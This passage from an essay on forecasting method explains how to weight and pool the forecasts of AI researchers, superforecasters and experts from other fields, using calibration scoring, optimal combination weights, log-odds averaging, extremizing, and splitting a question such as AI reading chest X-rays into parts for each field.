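A third approach is to judge people by their past accuracy and ignore their professions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters. Past accuracy had the strongest relationship with forecasting skill, and measures of expertise, such as education and publications, had the weakest. DellaVigna and Vivalt, who found no benefit from expertise in a field, also recommend giving more weight to people who have been accurate.

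Long-range forecasts take years to score, so Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, first tests experts on other questions. Cooke (2022) describes this method, which he calls the classical model, in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. An analyst writes about ten calibration questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. (Cooke's full version adds two more values.) The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities $p_i$ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

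The analyst then finds the share $s_i$ of the true answers that fell in each interval and, for N questions, calculates

$$D=2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

D is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The expert's accuracy score is the chance that someone whose probabilities were right would get a D at least as large as the expert's. With four intervals, the analyst looks up this chance in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

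Experts could earn a high accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative their answers are. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the low and high values. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off, and scales the remaining products so that they add up to 1. Here are three invented experts who answered 20 questions:

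| Expert | True answers in each interval | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 51% |
| Bolder | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 49% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0% |

Only 12 of the 20 answers fell within the overconfident expert's ranges, when about 18 should have. Even without a cut-off, this expert would get less than 1% of the weight. Information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three within a panel, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by being more precise.

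Cooke doesn't use the average Brier score for this purpose because it can fail to reveal an obvious failure. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same score whether 50 or all 100 come up heads, although 100 heads would show that the 50% forecast was wrong.

Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 53 of 58 studies, and on accuracy alone in 45. Those comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favors the method, but the weights also did better when he and his colleagues tested them on separate questions. To check whether the experts' records differed only by luck, Cooke shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. He estimates that luck could explain the differences in only a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

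Ten questions can identify only large differences in skill, as Cooke acknowledges. The bigger problem for AI is finding calibration questions that resemble the question being forecast. Questions about benchmark scores and company revenues due within a year would be reasonable for a forecast about 2027, but the XPT's results suggest they may be little use for choosing between forecasts about 2100.

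### The best weights for two groups

Suppose specialists and outsiders each forecast a number, such as a benchmark score, and neither group is too high or too low on average. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the spreads (standard deviations) of the specialists' and outsiders' errors, and r the correlation between those errors. If the specialists get weight w and the outsiders 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

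$$V=w^2s_1^2+(1-w)^2s_2^2+2w(1-w)\,r\,s_1s_2$$

V is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

$$w=\frac{s_2^2-r\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r\,s_1s_2}$$

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969. If the two groups are equally accurate, w is one half for any r below 1. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) suggests that equal performance is a plausible default when nobody can tell who is better. Across all 38 settled XPT questions, the groups were almost equally accurate.

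If the outsiders' errors are one and a half times as large as the specialists', so that $s_1=1$ and $s_2=1.5$, the answer depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Best weight for outsiders | Error spread with the best weights | Error spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

The specialists alone have an error spread of 1. Adding outsiders whose errors are unrelated to the specialists' reduces it by 17%, even though the outsiders are less accurate, but the reduction is under 2% when the correlation between the two groups' errors is 0.5. If the groups are instead weighted equally, the combined error spread is larger than the specialists' alone once the correlation exceeds 0.25.

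The weight reaches zero at r = 0.67 because this is the correlation that results when an outsider repeats the specialists' forecast with some random error of their own. The outsider's error is then the specialists' error plus noise, and the correlation between the two errors is exactly $s_1/s_2$, which here is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Such an outsider adds no information, whatever their credentials. An outsider with separate evidence, such as a hospital manager who knows why the last three software projects failed, can be worth listening to even if they are usually less accurate than the specialists.

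Above 0.67, the formula gives the outsiders a negative weight, which moves the forecast away from their opinion. If the specialists say 2040 and the outsiders say 2050, a weight of −0.64 on the outsiders gives a forecast of about 2034. This makes some mathematical sense, because when both groups miss in the same direction and the outsiders miss by more, the gap between them shows which way the specialists have erred.

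Negative weights are a bad idea in practice if r is a guess. Weights based on r = 0.9 reduce the error spread by 12% if the guess is right, but increase it by 42% if r is actually 0.5. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) found in *Too similar to combine?* that negative weights arise when people combine highly correlated forecasts of similar accuracy, and that estimates of the weights are very noisy in that situation. Setting negative weights to zero loses a little accuracy in theory but makes forecasts much more stable. Nobody has measured r for AI researchers and scientists in other fields, so the weight on out-of-field opinion should not go below zero.

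The ratio of 1.5 is also only an illustration. On the four AI questions in the XPT, the superforecasters' typical error was about 1.2 times the experts', which would give the superforecasters a weight of about 0.4 at r = 0 and about a third at r = 0.5. But both groups assigned too low a probability to all four outcomes, so the assumption that neither group is biased clearly failed.

### Pooling probabilities

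Probabilities need slightly different treatment, because a change from 1% to 2% is a much bigger change of opinion than one from 50% to 51%. Many forecasters therefore average log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. With weight w on the first forecast,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+(1-w)\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The XPT's forecasts of 24.6% and 9.7% have log-odds of −1.12 and −2.23. Averaging these with equal weights gives −1.68, or about 16%. Weights of 0.86 and 0.14, the best ones above for r = 0.5, give −1.28, or about 22%. Plain averages of the probabilities would give 17% and 22%, so the method hardly matters here. It matters more when one forecaster is nearly certain. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the plain average is 25.5% and the log-odds average is 9%. Averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to people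 who state extreme probabilities, which is a risk if some of them are outsiders unaware of how much they don't know.

All the pooled XPT figures are lower than the experts' own 24.6%, and the events happened. No average of the two groups could have corrected this, because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it. If both groups share an error b and have separate errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the combined error is

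$$w(b+e_1)+(1-w)(b+e_2)=b+we_1+(1-w)e_2$$

Changing the weights on combined forecasts affects only the errors the forecasts don't share. Kim and colleagues saw this with forecasts of European electricity demand, where operators publish provisional figures first and settled ones later. When they trained their methods on the provisional figures, the methods shared a bias, and combining them improved the forecasts in only four of seven zones. Combining methods trained on the settled figures improved the forecasts in all seven.

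*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes using past errors to adjust the combined forecast. For AI, that would mean raising forecasts of benchmark scores, which people have repeatedly underestimated. The same adjustment would have made forecasts of the novices' laboratory work worse, so it should apply only to questions similar to those it was derived from. Technology forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that experts and statistical models both underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies they examined.

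### When to push a pooled forecast further

The Good Judgment Project pushed its pooled probabilities towards 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. This isn't always justified. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias could be anything. Two experts have each seen one toss come up heads, so each gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses, there have been two heads, and the right answer is 3/4.

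Whether to extremize a pooled forecast therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different amounts of information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the case for extremizing weakens as forecasters share more information, and that the pooled forecast sometimes needs to be made less extreme. AI researchers and interested outsiders mostly read the same announcements and benchmark results, so there is little reason to extremize their pooled forecast much.

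Extremizing can also go in the wrong direction. The usual formula pushes away from 50%, but *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that it should push away from the base rate, which is how often such events happen. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain. Combining their evidence should raise the 30%, whereas the usual formula lowers it. In terms of odds, with o for the pooled forecast, b for the base rate and a for the strength of the push, the corrected formula is

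$$o'=b\left(\frac{o}{b}\right)^{a}$$

With the pooled XPT figure of 22% and a = 2, pushing away from 50% gives 7%. If leaps like those four normally happen 5% of the time, pushing away from that base rate gives 60%. The forecasters' answers are the same in both cases, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class.

### Ask each field about its own part

Many disagreements about AI combine questions from different fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that few people know both AI development and the areas where AI might do harm. Participants suggested skilled forecasters as a partial substitute but doubted that forecasters could handle such technical questions. Dividing a question by field avoids the need for one person who knows all the fields involved.

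Consider whether AI will read most chest X-rays in large American hospitals, with no radiologist checking each one, by the end of 2030. Three things have to happen, and the probabilities below are invented:

| Part of the question | Who should answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI can read the images as reliably as a radiologist | AI researchers, using a standard set by radiologists | 80% |
| Regulators approve unsupervised use, if it can | former regulators, medical-device lawyers | 40% |
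| Most large hospitals use it this way, if regulators approve | hospital managers, insurers, health economists | 25% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 8%. Raising the AI researchers' estimate from 80% to 95% would increase the result only to 9.5%, but raising the hospital managers' estimate from 25% to 50% would increase it to 16%. AI researchers are outsiders on two of the three parts, including the hospital managers' part, which matters most. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed partly because he used his knowledge of image recognition to answer a question about a job.

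The second and third probabilities have to be conditional on the parts before them. A former regulator who doubts that the technology will work shouldn't lower their estimate for that reason, because the AI researchers have already counted that doubt in theirs. The regulators also need to know what dates the AI researchers expect, because approval by 2030 is much more likely if AI is good enough in 2027 than if it gets there in 2029.

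In 2021, Savage and colleagues proposed handling this by having technical experts and experts on adoption and policy take turns, each group revising its forecast in light of what the other has said. In this example, AI researchers would first say when the system might be good enough. The regulators and managers would then say what evidence they would need before using it, and the AI researchers would reconsider how long it would take to collect. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. That doesn't prove they were more accurate, but wider ranges would probably be better calibrated, because the truth so often falls outside the ranges experts give.

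Researchers have divided questions in similar ways. In *Health Opportunity Costs*, policy experts made their judgments after considering clinical experts' views on particular diseases. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and separately what each would do to the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, and economists forecast 3.5% if progress was rapid. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve, so an AI researcher's knowledge of the next model wouldn't settle most of the disagreement.

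In a good division of labour, people supply only the judgments they can make reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts are poor at predicting the future cost of new energy technologies but can reliably rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Sievert and colleagues used the record of older technologies to convert such ratings into experience rates. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

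Dividing a question into parts can also introduce errors. If each group's estimate is 10% too low, multiplying three of them gives a result 27% too low, and adding more parts increases the error. The list of parts may also omit another route to the same result. For example, hospitals might send images to a company abroad that uses AI under different rules. A sensible check is to ask a few generalists the whole question as well and investigate any large difference.

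### When an outsider says it can't be done

An impossibility argument from another field should be examined as well as weighted, because it may contain a decisive point that every specialist has missed, or it may rest on an assumption that specialists gave up years ago. The first step is to find what the argument assumes about the technology's design. Newcomb assumed that a large aeroplane would be an enlarged copy of a small one, and van Rooij and her co-authors required a learning method that works on every possible distribution.

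The next step is to ask specialists whether a designer can avoid the assumption and, if they say yes, to ask for a demonstration. Specialists have reasons to be hopeful, and a workaround on paper is weaker evidence than one somebody has built. Bell told Newcomb that a designer could combine small machines, but the glider builders had flown such designs. It also helps to ask a specialist who works on a rival approach and would like to find a flaw in the answer.

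Suppose a physician argues that AI can't read X-rays unsupervised because these models make confident mistakes. The argument holds only if nothing catches the mistakes. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean catches them. A radiologist could do the same in a hospital, but then the AI would no longer be working unsupervised. If AI researchers can't offer another check, the physician has found a real obstacle, and the 80% in the first row should fall.

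How far the estimate falls depends on how often specialists see no way round an obstacle that engineers later overcome, as happened with Rutherford. Suppose specialists would have no answer 90% of the time if AI will miss the standard, and 45% of the time if it will meet it. The odds of success then halve from 4:1 to 2:1, so the probability of success drops from 80% to 67% and the final answer from 8% to just under 7%. A check that already worked in hospitals would raise the estimate instead.

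A scientist's standing should count for little once specialists have examined the assumption behind the argument, because the argument is as strong as that assumption. For the same reason, ten scientists who repeat one argument shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence. A famous name is still a fair reason to read an argument carefully, and it may be all there is to go on if nobody can follow the reasoning.

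### Choosing the numbers

Good evidence supports combining several people's forecasts and favouring those who have been accurate, at least on questions that resolve soon enough to score. The evidence for giving AI researchers extra weight on AI's capabilities is much weaker. It comes mainly from the XPT's four related surprises, and LEAP has since found no systematic differences between the professions it surveys. Forecasters have to use their own judgment to set the correlation between groups, the base rate for extremizing and the size of any correction for shared error, and to decide which field answers which part of the question.

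For questions about AI capability, a reasonable starting point is to give skilled generalists who follow AI a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 and specialists the rest. Scientists from other fields who have no separate evidence should get a weight close to zero, though their arguments still deserve checking. For questions about approval, adoption and economic effects, the specialists are the people who study those subjects, and AI researchers should get the smaller weight. On the XPT's four AI questions, giving the superforecasters a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 produces a pooled probability of 17–21%. Choosing the best weight in that range would have helped far less than realising that both groups' probabilities were too low.
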